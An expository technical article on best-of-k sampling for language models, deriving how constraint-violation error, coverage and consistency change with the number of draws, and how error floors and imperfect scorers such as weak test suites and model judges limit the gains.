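# Best-of-k sampling: how repeated draws trade cost for lower constraint-violation error, and how to estimate the trade-off by bootstrap

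## What best-of-k sampling is and what it is asked to do

Best-of-k sampling is a method for getting better output from a generative AI model without changing the model. A program sends the same prompt to the model k times, scores each answer, and returns only the one with the best score. With k = 1, this is ordinary use of the model. A larger k takes more computation, but the user hopes it will produce an answer that comes closer to meeting the requirements in the prompt.

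The *generator* is the model together with its prompt and sampling settings, all of which stay fixed. Each output is a *candidate*. Candidates are drawn independently, so writing ten versions in one reply or revising a first draft is not best-of-k sampling. The *scorer* is whatever ranks the candidates. It can be a simple rule such as a word count, a suite of software tests, a second model acting as judge, or a reward model, which developers train on human comparisons to predict which outputs people would prefer. An *exact scorer* measures what the user cares about, while most scorers only approximate it. Many papers write N or n instead of k, and OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart’s law* gives "rejection sampling" and "reranking" as other names for the method.

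Much of the appeal of best-of-k sampling is that it needs little access to the model. Schweisthal, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Best-of-N policy evaluation for inference-time alignment*, give the example of a car manufacturer that wants a third-party in-car assistant to suit its customers. The manufacturer can't retrain the model, but it can send prompts, draw several answers and choose among them. Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, describe the method as widely used, despite theoretical doubts about what happens when the scorer is a flawed reward model.

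In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, an early use of best-of-k sampling with reward models, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) went up to best-of-2048 on summaries of Reddit posts, as a simple but inefficient way to test what a reward model rewards. In *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) used pass@k, the share of programming problems for which at least one of k programs passes the tests. Kulal and colleagues had used the same measure in 2019.

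### Why one prompt gives different outputs

A language model writes one token, which is a word or part of a word, at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token, and the software draws one at random according to those probabilities. A different draw early on can change the rest of the text.

The *temperature*, T, controls how random the draw is. In effect, it raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to one. If the model gives two tokens probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 at T = 1, these become about 0.94 and 0.06 at T = 0.5, and about 0.67 and 0.33 at T = 2. Near zero, the most likely token is drawn almost every time, so the k candidates are nearly identical and picking the best of them gains almost nothing.

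The right temperature therefore depends on k. Chen and colleagues found that one of their smaller models did best at T = 0.2 with a single try at each problem and at T = 0.8 with a hundred. Only one of the hundred tries has to be right, so more variety can help even if it lowers average quality. Comparisons across k are slightly awkward as a result, because temperature is part of the generator. If the temperature is chosen for k = 100 and used for the whole curve, the result at k = 1 is probably worse than it needed to be.

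Random sampling also matters in long tasks. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) tested customer-service agents, models that look up orders and change bookings for a customer played by another model. It repeated each task with the same instructions and database, but sampling the two models' messages made the runs differ, so a success rate from one run is partly luck. Yet *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) finds that many papers report only the single-attempt success rate, and too often estimate it from a single run.

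### Violation error

A constraint is any requirement in the prompt that an output can meet or miss, such as "at most 200 words" or "do not mention the price". *Violation error* measures how far an output is from meeting its constraints, and zero means it meets all of them. The error is 0 or 1 for a pass/fail constraint and a distance for a graded one, so under a graded 200-word limit, a 400-word summary has a larger error than a 210-word one.

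Suppose a user asks for a rewrite of a news article in about 300 words, at a level a twelve-year-old can read. Software can measure length with a word count and reading level with the Flesch-Kincaid formula, which estimates a school grade from sentence length and syllables per word. Words and school grades are different units, so errors in them can't be added directly. In *A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation*, Chang, Schnabel and colleagues (2025) therefore rescaled each attribute so that the range covering the middle 95% of their 8,303 source texts runs from 0 to 1. The request and the rewrite are then points in a space of attributes, and the error is the straight-line distance between them.

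Suppose the request is for a reading difficulty of 0.40 and a length of 0.30, and a rewrite scores 0.52 and 0.35. It misses by 0.12 and 0.05, so its error is √(0.12² + 0.05²) = 0.13. The error also depends on how the measures are scaled. If the source texts had varied less in length, the same number of extra words would have added more to the error, and a different rewrite might have had the lowest error.

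Chang and colleagues also count unrequested changes toward the error, because they treat "leave everything else alone" as a constraint. When they told Meta's Llama 3.3 70B to make texts harder to read, without mentioning formality, the rewrites also tended to become more formal, which added to the error.

With several pass/fail constraints, error can be measured in two ways. The strict measure is 0 only if every constraint holds, while the lenient one is the share of constraints that fail. Chen and colleagues describe APPS, a coding benchmark whose creators reported both measures, adding the lenient one because strict scores were so low that comparisons were noisy.

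A tolerance turns a graded error into a pass or fail, and the choice of tolerance can affect how models rank. *Claw-Eval* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents, sets its pass mark at a score of 0.75 and ranks models by how often they pass all three of three attempts. Moving the mark to 0.70 or 0.80 barely changes the ranking, but at 0.90 the agreement with the original ranking falls to 0.74, where 1 means the same order.

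For a running example, suppose that the generator has produced ten rewrites of one article from one prompt, with these violation errors (made-up numbers, in ascending order):

0.05, 0.12, 0.18, 0.22, 0.27, 0.31, 0.36, 0.44, 0.52, 0.70

A *pool* is a set of candidates like this one, generated and scored once and then reused. This pool's mean error, 0.317, is the natural estimate of the error from a single draw. With a tolerance of 0.20, three of the ten rewrites pass.

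### Coverage, the kept candidate and consistency

Four rewrites drawn from that pool might have errors of 0.36, 0.12, 0.52 and 0.27. Three different quantities could measure whether the generator succeeded, and people often quote one of them as if it were another.

*Coverage*, also called pass@k, is the probability that at least one of k candidates meets the constraints. This draw counts as a success because one rewrite has an error of 0.12, which is within the tolerance. The *error of the kept candidate* also depends on the scorer. An exact scorer selects the rewrite with error 0.12, but a scorer that rewards fluent prose could select the one with error 0.52. *Consistency*, written pass^k, is the probability that all k candidates meet the constraints. This draw fails on that measure because three of the four rewrites are outside the tolerance.

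Best-of-k sampling is meant to reduce the violation error of the candidate it keeps. The *trade-off curve* plots the expected value of this error against k or against cost. With an exact scorer, this value is the expected smallest error among k draws. *Pass@K Policy Optimization* (Walder and Karkhanis, 2025) defines the corresponding quantity for scores, the expected best score among k samples, as the graded counterpart of pass@k.

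Coverage can be much higher than the success rate a user gets. Chen and colleagues tested a version of Codex, OpenAI's early code-writing model, on 164 programming problems. With one sample per problem, it solved 37.7% of them. They then drew a hundred samples per problem and kept the one with the highest average token log-probability under the model, which solved 44.5%. Selecting with the problems' own unit tests instead solved 77.5%. This last number is coverage, because the tests define success and so always identify a correct program if the batch contains one. For about a third of the problems, then, the batch contained a working program that the log-probability rule did not select. The 77.5% figure is therefore an accurate measure of best-of-100 performance only for a user who has the tests.

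As k grows, the chance of at least one success rises, but consistency, the chance that all k attempts succeed, falls. If each attempt at a task succeeds with probability 0.8, four independent attempts include at least one success 99.8% of the time, but all four succeed only 41% of the time. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) uses the first measure to assess whether retries can recover from a failure and the second to assess whether success is reproducible.

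Yao and colleagues introduced pass^k because a customer who needs a flight changed gets one conversation. GPT-4o, a leading model at the time, completed about 61% of their retail tasks on a single attempt and about 25% on all eight attempts. If every task had been equally hard, the model would have succeeded eight times in a row on only about 2% of them (0.61 to the eighth power). The tasks clearly varied in difficulty, and the model completed some of them almost every time. Averaging any of these measures over many prompts hides that variation.

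Models have become far stronger since then, but the gap between the measures has not closed. On 24 November 2026 Google DeepMind released a benchmark of easy questions, which *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) describes as a test of the reliability floor. One question shows a picture and asks how many of the coffee mugs at the front have no steam rising from them. The benchmark has 544 prompts in families of four close variants, and 52 of the prompts test whether a model follows strict formatting instructions or prohibitions. The top five of the 18 models answered 96% to 98% of prompts correctly on a single attempt and had 100% coverage over four tries. They averaged 85.8% when success had to hold across repeated runs and across the variants in a family. The best result on this stricter measure was 92.4%, from a model that *An AI reliability test scored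 one chatbot at over 92 percent* (Rojas, 2026) identifies as OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra.

Those figures probably overstate how inconsistent the models are on easy questions in general, because Kelly and colleagues kept a seed question only if at least one of five calibration models got it wrong at least once in four tries. But their reason for measuring consistency doesn't depend on the exact size of the gap. Someone who automates a routine task needs it to work on every run, and neither coverage nor single-attempt accuracy measures that.

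Best-of-k can turn coverage into consistency if the scorer recognises a good answer. For the earlier task with a success rate of 0.8, best-of-4 with an exact scorer gives a correct answer 99.8% of the time. A user who runs the whole procedure four times gets four correct answers about 99.4% of the time, up from 41% with single draws. The generator still fails as often as before, but the user no longer sees most of its failures. An exact scorer for a word limit takes one line of code, but the coffee-mug task has no such check, and a scorer for it would have to solve much the same problem as the model.

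### The bootstrap

Since the candidates are random, the result of one best-of-4 run depends on luck, and the trade-off curve is an average over many runs. Running the procedure afresh hundreds of times for every value of k would take an enormous number of samples. Generating one pool and drawing from it repeatedly takes far fewer. OpenAI and Schweisthal and colleagues both reuse a single set of samples for different values of k, though they average over all subsets of a given size instead of drawing subsets at random. The *bootstrap*, which the statistician Bradley Efron introduced in 1979, recomputes a statistic on random resamples of existing data to learn how that statistic behaves. To imitate best-of-4, a program draws four of the ten errors at random, records the smallest, repeats this a few thousand times and takes the average. To find out how much an estimate depends on which ten rewrites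 happened to be in the pool, it builds new pools of ten by drawing with replacement, so that some values appear twice and others not at all. One such resample is 0.05, 0.12, 0.12, 0.22, 0.27, 0.27, 0.36, 0.44, 0.70, 0.70, with a mean of 0.325 where the original had 0.317. The spread of that mean over thousands of resamples estimates how far it would have moved if the generator had produced ten different rewrites. About a third of the resamples lack the best rewrite, and none can contain an error below 0.05, even if the generator would have produced one on the eleventh draw.

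## How violation error falls as k grows

We assume for now that the scorer is exact, so the program always keeps the candidate with the smallest violation error. The trade-off curve then depends only on the generator's errors, and we can derive its shape using probability theory.

### A pass/fail constraint

Take one prompt with a pass/fail constraint, and let p be the probability that a single candidate meets it. Best-of-k fails only if all k candidates fail. Each fails with probability 1 − p and the draws are independent, so the failure rate is

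(1 − p)^k

Three of the ten rewrites in the running example are within the tolerance of 0.20, so p is 0.3. The failure rate is 0.70 with one draw, 0.49 with two, 0.24 with four and 0.06 with eight. Each extra draw removes 30% of the remaining failures, so the reduction shrinks from 21 percentage points for the second draw to 15 for the third and 10 for the fourth.

Getting the failure rate below 1% takes 13 draws if p is 0.3 and 228 if p is 0.02. For small p, the number is roughly 4.6/p, so a constraint that the generator meets half as often needs about twice as many draws.

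All of this assumes that the draws are independent, as separate calls with the same prompt and settings should be. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *When More Sampling Hurts*, checked this using logs from a small Llama model that attempted 500 maths problems 256 times each in each of five sessions. The success rate on each problem hardly varied between sessions beyond what chance would produce (estimated correlation 0.0007).

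### A graded constraint

For graded error, let F(x) be the probability that one candidate has an error of x or less. The best of k candidates has an error above x only if all of them do, which happens with probability (1 − F(x))^k. The average of a quantity that can't be negative equals the area under the curve of its probability of exceeding x. The expected error of the kept candidate is therefore

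e(k) = ∫ (1 − F(x))^k dx

with the integral running from zero upwards. The pass/fail formula is a special case. If the error is always 0 or 1, then 1 − F(x) equals 1 − p everywhere between 0 and 1, and the area is (1 − p)^k.

Subtracting e(k + 1) from e(k) gives the value of one more draw:

e(k) − e(k + 1) = ∫ F(x) (1 − F(x))^k dx

Raising k by one multiplies the nonnegative integrand at every x by 1 − F(x), which is between 0 and 1. With an exact scorer, an extra draw therefore never increases the expected error, and each draw reduces it by no more than the one before. This holds for any generator and any way of measuring error. Expected error can't stay nearly flat for the first ten draws and then drop sharply at the eleventh, so a measured curve with that shape is due to noise or an inexact scorer.

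How fast the gains shrink depends on F. In the simplest case, the error is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, so F(x) = x and the expected error after k draws, the integral of (1 − x)^k, is 1/(k + 1). This is 0.5 with one draw, 0.2 with four and 0.01 with ninety-nine.

For large k only the low end of the distribution matters, because the best of many candidates nearly always comes from there. Suppose that F(x) is close to c·x^a when x is near zero, for some positive constants c and a. Then (1 − F(x))^k is close to exp(−k·c·x^a), and substituting u = k·c·x^a into the integral gives

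e(k) ≈ Γ(1 + 1/a) · (c·k)^(−1/a)

where Γ is the gamma function, an extension of factorials to fractions. The error falls like k^(−1/a), so halving it takes 2^a times as many draws. The uniform case has a = 1, where doubling k halves the error.

When the error is a distance in a space of attributes, as in the steerability work of Chang and colleagues, the exponent a is the number of attributes, provided the generator scatters its rewrites smoothly around the requested point. The chance of landing within distance x of that point then grows like a length, area or volume, in proportion to x for one attribute, x² for two and x³ for three. Halving the error on reading level alone therefore takes twice as many draws. Halving the combined error on reading level, length and formality takes eight times as many, and with five attributes it takes 32 times as many. Best-of-k is a poor way to get precise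 control over several graded attributes unless the generator's rewrites already cluster tightly around the target.

This power law is one case of a classical result about extremes, which *Demystifying LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) reviews for its model of inference-time scaling. If the best of many independent draws has a limiting distribution after suitable rescaling, that distribution is one of three kinds. Errors whose distribution starts at a hard lower limit and grows as a power of x lead to the Weibull distribution. Normally distributed errors lead to the Gumbel distribution, and their best value improves far more slowly. *First Finish Search* (2025), a paper on efficient test-time scaling, gives the expected minimum of k normal draws as μ − σ√(2 log k), where μ is the mean and σ the standard deviation.

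Violation error can't be exactly normal, since it can't go below zero, but it can be close to normal when the generator misses by a wide margin. Suppose a model asked for a short essay overshoots the limit by 400 words on average, with a standard deviation of 50. The best of ten essays is still about 323 words over, and the best of a hundred about 275 over, so ten times the compute reduces the error by only 48 words. In this situation it's better to change the prompt. The square-root formula holds only in the limit and overestimates the improvement at practical values of k. For ten draws it gives 2.15 standard deviations, while the exact figure is 1.54.

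### The error floor for one prompt

If the generator never produces an error below some value m, then F(x) is zero for every x below m. The factor (1 − F(x))^k stays at 1 there however large k becomes, and the formula splits into

e(k) = m + ∫ (1 − F(x))^k dx

with the integral now starting at m. The integral shrinks to nothing as k grows and m remains. This is the *error floor*.

If the generator could write only the ten rewrites in the running example, all equally likely, the floor would be 0.05. The last column of this table gives the formula's values for this case, next to those for the two simpler shapes.

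| k | Failure rate with p = 0.3 | Expected error, uniform between 0 and 1 | Expected error, ten rewrites |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.317 |
| 2 | 0.49 | 0.33 | 0.213 |
| 4 | 0.24 | 0.20 | 0.141 |
| 8 | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.094 |
| 16 | 0.003 | 0.06 | 0.065 |
| 32 | 0.00001 | 0.03 | 0.052 |

Going from 16 to 32 draws halves the uniform error but cuts the ten-rewrite error by only a fifth, because most of the remaining error is the floor. The first and last columns describe the same ten rewrites. With 16 draws, the user almost certainly has a rewrite within the tolerance of 0.20, so someone who only needs a pass can stop there or earlier, though more draws would still reduce the graded error slightly. With a tolerance of 0.04, which is below the floor, p would be zero and no number of draws would produce a pass.

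### Several constraints at once

If a generator meets each of a prompt's five constraints 90% of the time, and the constraints are independent, one candidate meets all five with probability 0.9^5, or 59%. With twenty such constraints, the probability is 12%. The failure rate of best-of-k depends on this joint probability. Reducing that rate to 1% takes 2 draws with one constraint, 6 with five and 36 with twenty.

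Successes in different candidates don't add up. One rewrite may have the right length and another the right reading level, while none has both. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?*, state this as an inequality for tasks with two parts, which a single run solves with probabilities a₁ and a₂. If the parts are independent, then for two or more runs

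1 − (1 − a₁a₂)^k < [1 − (1 − a₁)^k] · [1 − (1 − a₂)^k]

The left side is the chance that at least one run gets both parts right, and the right side is the chance of covering both when each part has its own set of runs. With four runs and a 0.5 probability of getting each part right, these chances are 68% and 88%. A program that could check and keep a finished part would do better than one that starts again each time, but it would no longer be doing best-of-k sampling.

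Real constraints are not quite independent. In *COMPLEXIF*, Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave 14 models 1,245 conversations with one to three format constraints each, such as starting every sentence with the last word of the previous one, and checked the final response with a program. Several of the models now have stronger successors. On average, a model met every constraint in 33.4% of tasks with one constraint, 20.5% of those with two and 12.5% of those with three. The share of individual constraints met stayed between 33% and 40% in all three groups, so the added constraints were no harder to satisfy, and the drop came from having to satisfy them together.

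Stronger models did not generally lose a smaller share of their success rate as constraints were added. The Claude and open-weight models succeeded 16% to 41% of the time with one constraint, and each fell to about a third of its own rate with three. The two Gemini models fell to about half of theirs.

Xu and colleagues also tested the multiplication rule directly. Every model did better than independence would predict, by about 3 percentage points with two constraints and 6 with three. They attribute this to some tasks being hard for every constraint in them, so that failures fall on the same responses. A user who multiplies the separate pass rates will then slightly underestimate p. When constraints conflict, however, the product can be well above p. For example, a tight word limit makes it harder to include every requested detail.

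The rule fits better in long coding jobs. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) ran ten models through 280 chains of twenty requests each, and compared the share of chains completed without failure with the share predicted by a constant failure rate per request. The prediction was too high for every model, but only by 0.6 to 2.9 percentage points. Even the best model, with a failure rate of just 2.8% per request, completed only 55.7% of chains without failure, against a predicted 56.8%.

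### Averaging over prompts

On COMPLEXIF's three-constraint tasks, best-of-35 with an exact scorer would almost certainly not bring failures below 1%, because the tasks vary in difficulty. It would if each task had the average success rate of 12.5%. Xu and colleagues studied difficulty on 1,168 tasks with one, two or three constraints. None of the fourteen models solved 421 of them, and all fourteen solved 46.

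Over a set of prompts, the average failure rate is E[(1 − p)^k], where E denotes the average over prompts. Putting the average p into the formula gives a different result. Suppose that half the prompts have p = 0.5 and half have p = 0.02. At k = 10, the easy prompts fail about one time in a thousand and the hard ones fail 82% of the time, so the average failure rate is 41%. The average p is 0.26, and using it in the formula gives 0.74^10, or 5%. At k = 100, the true rate is still 6.6%, while the formula with the average p gives practically zero.

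The error is always in this direction. The function (1 − p)^k is convex in p, meaning it curves upwards, so its average over prompts is never less than its value at the mean p (Jensen's inequality). Bay and Yearick use this to prove that the familiar formula with the mean p gives an upper limit on coverage, which real coverage reaches only if every prompt is equally hard. More spread in difficulty around the same mean can only widen the gap.

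The first few draws usually succeed on the easy prompts, so the prompts still failing after several draws are mostly hard ones, and the next draw is less likely to succeed on them. In the example, hard prompts make up two thirds of the failures after one draw and 99.9% after ten.

Measured gaps of this kind are large. Liu and colleagues paired maths problems and counted a run as successful only if it got both answers right. Averaged over eight models, the success rate rose from 8.2% with one run to 33.3% with the largest number of runs tried (128 for seven of the models and 32 for the other). If every model had an 8.2% chance of solving each pair in each run, even 32 runs would have solved about 94% of the pairs. The comparison is rough because the single runs used different sampling settings, but no plausible change of settings would close a gap that size.

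Because tasks differ in difficulty, two generators can also have the same coverage at one k but quite different curves. *Bank-World* (2026), a test of agents on banking work, gave each model eight attempts at each of 25 tasks. In one of its settings, the models labelled Grok and Sol each completed 20 tasks at least once, so their coverage at k = 8 was 80%. But Sol completed eight tasks on every attempt, and Grok only one. Best-of-8 with an exact scorer would add much more to Grok's single-attempt performance than to Sol's. No single value of p could produce Sol's results, since it never completed five of the tasks and always completed eight.

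### How mixed difficulty produces a power law

Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Monkeys*, studied how coverage changes as k reaches the hundreds or thousands. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of real software issues from GitHub, DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct solved 15.9% of issues with one sample and 56% with 250. The best system at the time solved 43% with one sample. If each sample had a 15.9% chance of solving any given issue, 27 samples would have been enough to solve 99% of them.

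Brown and colleagues noticed that coverage often rises by a roughly constant amount each time k is multiplied by ten, and that a simple curve fits it:

coverage ≈ exp(−a·k^(−b))

Once coverage is high, the curve gives a failure rate of about a·k^(−b), which is a power law. The constants a and b are fitted for each model and benchmark, and this a is unrelated to the exponent for graded error.

That is odd, because the failure rate on any one problem falls exponentially, which is much faster than a power law. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, plotted 128 maths problems from the same data individually and found the exponential fall in each one, with the power law appearing only in the average.

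A Beta distribution of p shows how this can happen. It is a flexible family of distributions between 0 and 1, with a density proportional to p^(α−1)·(1 − p)^(β−1). A small α means many prompts with p close to zero. Multiplying the density by (1 − p)^k only raises the second exponent, so the average failure rate is

E[(1 − p)^k] = B(α, β + k) / B(α, β)

where B(α, β), the beta function, is the constant that makes the density add up to one. In terms of gamma functions, the right-hand side equals

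[Γ(α + β) / Γ(β)] · [Γ(β + k) / Γ(α + β + k)]

The first bracket doesn't depend on k, and the second approaches k^(−α) as k grows. The failure rate averaged over prompts therefore falls in proportion to k^(−α) for large k, even though each prompt's failure rate falls exponentially. β affects the height of the curve but not its exponent.

With α = 0.5 and β = 1.5, the average p is 0.25. The failure rate is 34% at k = 10, 11% at k = 100 and 3.6% at k = 1,000. If all prompts had p = 0.25, the failure rate would be 5.6% at k = 10 and negligible at k = 100. Bay and Yearick point out that halving the failure rate takes a fixed number of extra draws under an exponential, but under the power law it multiplies the number of draws by 2^(1/α), which is four when α is 0.5.

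The result doesn't depend on the Beta distribution. Schaeffer and colleagues proved that if the density of p near zero behaves like C·p^(b−1), for positive constants C and b, then for large k

−log(coverage) ≈ C·Γ(b)·k^(−b)

They also proved the converse under mild conditions: if coverage follows such a law, the density near zero must have that form. The two are linked because, after k draws, prompts with p well above 1/k have almost certainly succeeded, so nearly all the remaining failures come from prompts with p around 1/k or lower. The share of such prompts is proportional to k^(−b). *More Bang for the Buck* (Meir, Keidar and colleagues, 2026) derives the same formula in two lines by substituting z = pk into the average.

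In the maths data, the fitted exponent b rose with model size, from 0.194 for the smallest Pythia model (70 million parameters) to 0.370 for the largest (12 billion). Halving −log(coverage) would take about 36 times as many draws for the smallest model and 6.5 times as many for the largest. These models were weak even in 2024, so the figures shouldn't be applied to current models, but they show how slowly −log(coverage) can fall under a power law.

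For some sets of prompts, the average failure rate does not follow a power law. If every p is above some minimum, the rate eventually falls exponentially. Schaeffer and colleagues found an example in data on jailbreaking, where attackers try repeatedly to get a model to comply with harmful requests. Six models followed power laws with exponents between 0.26 and 0.49. For Llama 3 8B, the attackers succeeded on every request within their budget, so there was no group of nearly impossible requests, and the failure rate fell faster than any power law.

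A power law may therefore not hold on a user's own prompts. Schaeffer and colleagues suspect that the pattern arises partly because people who build benchmarks choose problems with a wide spread of difficulty. They also suspect that researchers are more likely to notice and publish a clean power law than a messy curve. A company that sends thousands of near-identical requests for product descriptions might see a curve much closer to an exponential. Forecasts for values of k beyond those anyone has sampled are also uncertain, because they depend on the law continuing to hold.

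Meir and colleagues describe exponents b below 1 as the common case. They conclude that the average number of draws needed for a first success is then infinite, because a few nearly impossible prompts dominate the average. If a program keeps drawing on each prompt until it succeeds before moving to the next, the number of prompts it solves grows only like t^b, where t is the total number of draws. With b = 0.5, four times as many draws solve twice as many prompts. Best-of-k with a fixed k limits this slowdown by abandoning a prompt after k failures.

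Variation in difficulty across prompts slows the fall in error most when success is all or nothing. With graded error, if F(x) is close to c·x^a near zero for every prompt, with the same a but a different c, the average error still falls like k^(−1/a). Harder prompts have a smaller c, which raises the whole curve but doesn't change the exponent unless those prompts are extremely hard.

### Prompts that never succeed

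If a fraction π₀ of the prompts have p = 0, they contribute π₀ to the average failure rate at every k. The other prompts' failure rates fall towards zero as k grows, so the average approaches π₀, which is the error floor for pass/fail scoring. For graded error, the floor for a set of prompts is the average of the individual prompts' floors.

A language model sampled at ordinary settings gives almost any text some tiny probability, so p is rarely exactly zero, but one chance in a billion is effectively zero for any realistic budget. True zeros usually come from the task, such as a length cap that cuts off every correct answer or two constraints that contradict each other. Xu and colleagues had to discard a constraint that accepted only a fixed list of 27 European capitals in a fixed order, since no response could contain just that list and also answer the user. Checkers can also cause zeros.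 When Xu and colleagues updated their checking code, the reference answers to three tasks stopped passing.

It is hard to tell whether p is zero or just small. In the BOBA test, all ten models failed the same 44 of the 280 chains on their first attempt. After eight attempts per model, 19 chains (about 7%) had still not been completed by any model. Those 19 may be impossible for these models, or just very hard. Eight failures by a single model are even weaker evidence, since a model with p = 0.1 on a task fails all eight attempts 43% of the time.

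The floor also depends on the generator. One COMPLEXIF constraint requires a 26-sentence story whose sentences begin with the letters A to Z in order. Twelve of the models failed all 369 of their combined attempts, though their average success rate could still be as high as about 0.8%. Gemini 3.1 Pro succeeded on 4 of 31 tasks and Gemini 3.5 Flash on 2 of 31. For users of the other twelve models, switching generators would probably help more than any affordable increase in k.

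The converse theorem of Schaeffer and colleagues assumes that no prompts sit exactly at p = 0. Any that do put a floor under the failure rate, and an unnoticed floor can distort a fitted power law. If 5% of the prompts in the earlier Beta example (α = 0.5, β = 1.5) are impossible, the failure rate is 37% at k = 10 and 16% at k = 100. A straight line through those two points on logarithmic axes gives an exponent of 0.37, compared with 0.48 without the floor. The line predicts failure rates of 6.6% at k = 1,000 and 2.8% at k = 10,000, but the true rates are 8.4% and 6.1%, and no number of draws will bring them below 5%.

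## What an imperfect scorer does to the gain

So far the program has always kept the candidate with the smallest violation error. Most real scorers sometimes rank a worse candidate first, and extra draws don't correct those mistakes. These mistakes set an error floor that can be far above the generator's.

### A checker that accepts some bad outputs

For one prompt, the program draws k candidates, runs a pass/fail checker on each, and returns one of the accepted candidates at random. As before, p is the probability that a candidate is good, meaning it meets the constraints. The checker accepts a good candidate with probability t and a bad one with probability f, so an exact checker has t = 1 and f = 0.

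A single candidate is both good and accepted with probability pt, and both bad and accepted with probability (1 − p)f. The share of bad candidates among the accepted ones is therefore

floor = (1 − p)f / (pt + (1 − p)f)

This formula doesn't contain k. More draws make it more likely that the checker accepts something, but they don't change the probability that an accepted candidate is bad.

Suppose that p = 0.7, t = 0.95 and f = 0.10. Of 1,000 candidates, 700 are good and the checker accepts 665 of them. It also accepts 30 of the 300 bad ones. The floor is 30/695, or 4.3%. With probability 0.305^k the checker rejects the whole batch, and if the program then returns a rejected candidate at random, the error is

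e(k) = 0.043 + 0.842 · 0.305^k

With the imperfect scorer, the violation rate is 30% at k = 1 and 5.0% at k = 4, compared with 0.8% at k = 4 for an exact scorer. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, derives the same floor but counts a fully rejected batch as a failure, which gives 33.5% at k = 1 and 5.1% at k = 4.

The floor depends heavily on p. The checker multiplies the odds that a candidate is bad by f/t, about 0.105 here. This is a large reduction, but on a hard prompt the odds start very high. The table compares this prompt with one where p is only 0.1.

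| k | p = 0.7, exact scorer | p = 0.7, checker | p = 0.1, exact scorer | p = 0.1, checker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30% | 90% | 90% |
| 4 | 0.8% | 5.0% | 66% | 71% |
| 16 | almost 0 | 4.3% | 19% | 51% |
| 64 | almost 0 | 4.3% | 0.1% | 49% |

On the hard prompt, the checker looks nearly as good as an exact scorer at k = 4. Iyengar proves that false acceptances can lower the success rate by at most k times f, so a small trial may not reveal them. By k = 64, almost half of the delivered outputs are bad, even though the checker accepted nearly all of them.

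### Weak test suites

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) measured this floor for code in *Inference Scaling fLaws*. HumanEval, the 164 problems on which Chen and colleagues tested Codex, has only a few unit tests per problem, and an extended version, HumanEval+, has many more. Stroebl and colleagues used the original tests as the scorer and the extended ones as the truth, and did the same with a second benchmark, MBPP. Many programs passed the original tests but failed the extended ones. The 77.5% coverage that Chen and colleagues reported for a hundred samples therefore probably includes some incorrect programs.

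The weaker a model was, the larger the share of its passing programs that were wrong. Several models had an error floor so high that even with unlimited draws they would have been less accurate than a single answer from GPT-4o. These models are old, but whenever a strong model's error on one attempt is below a weak model's floor, no k will make the weak model as accurate.

Stroebl and colleagues also asked how many draws are worthwhile if a wrong program does harm. They gave a correct program a value of 1, no program a value of 0, and a wrong program that passed the tests a penalty. With a penalty of 4, the best k was 5 or less for all four models compared, even though the draws themselves were not penalized. With a large enough penalty, it was best to draw no programs at all. The best k is low because the problems left after a few draws are mostly hard ones, on which a program that passes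 is more likely to be wrong.

*Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) found the same pattern in mathematical reasoning. It grouped prompts by how many attempts the model needed before an answer passed the checker, and had human experts re-mark the passing answers. The share of false passes rose with the number of attempts. Language models acting as judges underestimated this share, so a user who audits a checker with another model may think the checker is more reliable than it is.

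A stronger generator has a lower floor because its p is higher. On three coding benchmarks, Iyengar found that f also rises with the generator's ability, so a wrong program from a better model is more likely to pass. The rise in p can outweigh this effect. With t = 0.95, a model with p = 0.3 and f = 0.1 has a floor of 20%, while one with p = 0.9 and f = 0.3 has a floor of 3%.

Asking a judge several times and taking the majority verdict doesn't always help. Suppose half the candidates are correct and the judge accepts each of these 90% of the time. A third of the wrong ones look convincing and pass 60% of the time, and the other wrong ones never pass. With one call per candidate, the floor is 18%. With many calls, the majority accepts all the correct candidates and all the convincing wrong ones, and the floor rises to 25%. Under Iyengar's condition, the majority vote does harm when it increases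 f by a larger factor than it increases t. Real judges met this condition on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, but not on GPQA, a set of hard science questions. On MATH-500, a third of the wrong answers were accepted by at least six of eight judges.

Using different judges helps only to the extent that they make different mistakes. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) gives a theoretical argument for combining reward models, but correlated errors limit the benefit in practice. Bay and Yearick cite a measurement of nine judge models whose errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so their nine votes carry about as much information as two independent votes.

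### Scorers with a threshold

Most scorers return a number, and the user can choose the threshold a candidate must reach to pass. A stricter threshold lowers both t and f. The *ROC curve* plots t against f for every threshold. Dorner, Chen and colleagues (2025) proved in *ROC-n-reroll* that, for one prompt whose candidates are each either correct or incorrect, this curve and p fully determine the accuracy of best-of-k.

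Their formula for the error can be built up in steps. Rank a wrong candidate by the fraction F of wrong candidates that score at least as high, which is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. Another candidate scores lower than this one with probability

ψ(F) = (1 − p)(1 − F) + p(1 − T(F))

where T(F) is the height of the ROC curve at F. The program returns the wrong candidate if all k − 1 others score lower. Any of the k candidates could be the wrong one, each with probability 1 − p, so

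e(k) = (1 − p) · k · ∫ ψ(F)^(k−1) dF

with the integral running from 0 to 1. For an exact scorer T(F) is 1 everywhere, and the formula reduces to (1 − p)^k.

At k = 2, the gain over a single draw is 2p(1 − p)(A − ½), where A is the area under the ROC curve. This area is the probability that a random correct candidate outscores a random wrong one. With p = 0.7, a scorer with A = 0.8 lowers the error by 12.6 percentage points, while an exact one lowers it by 21. As k grows, however, only the highest scores matter. The error approaches

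(1 − p) / (p·T′(0) + 1 − p)

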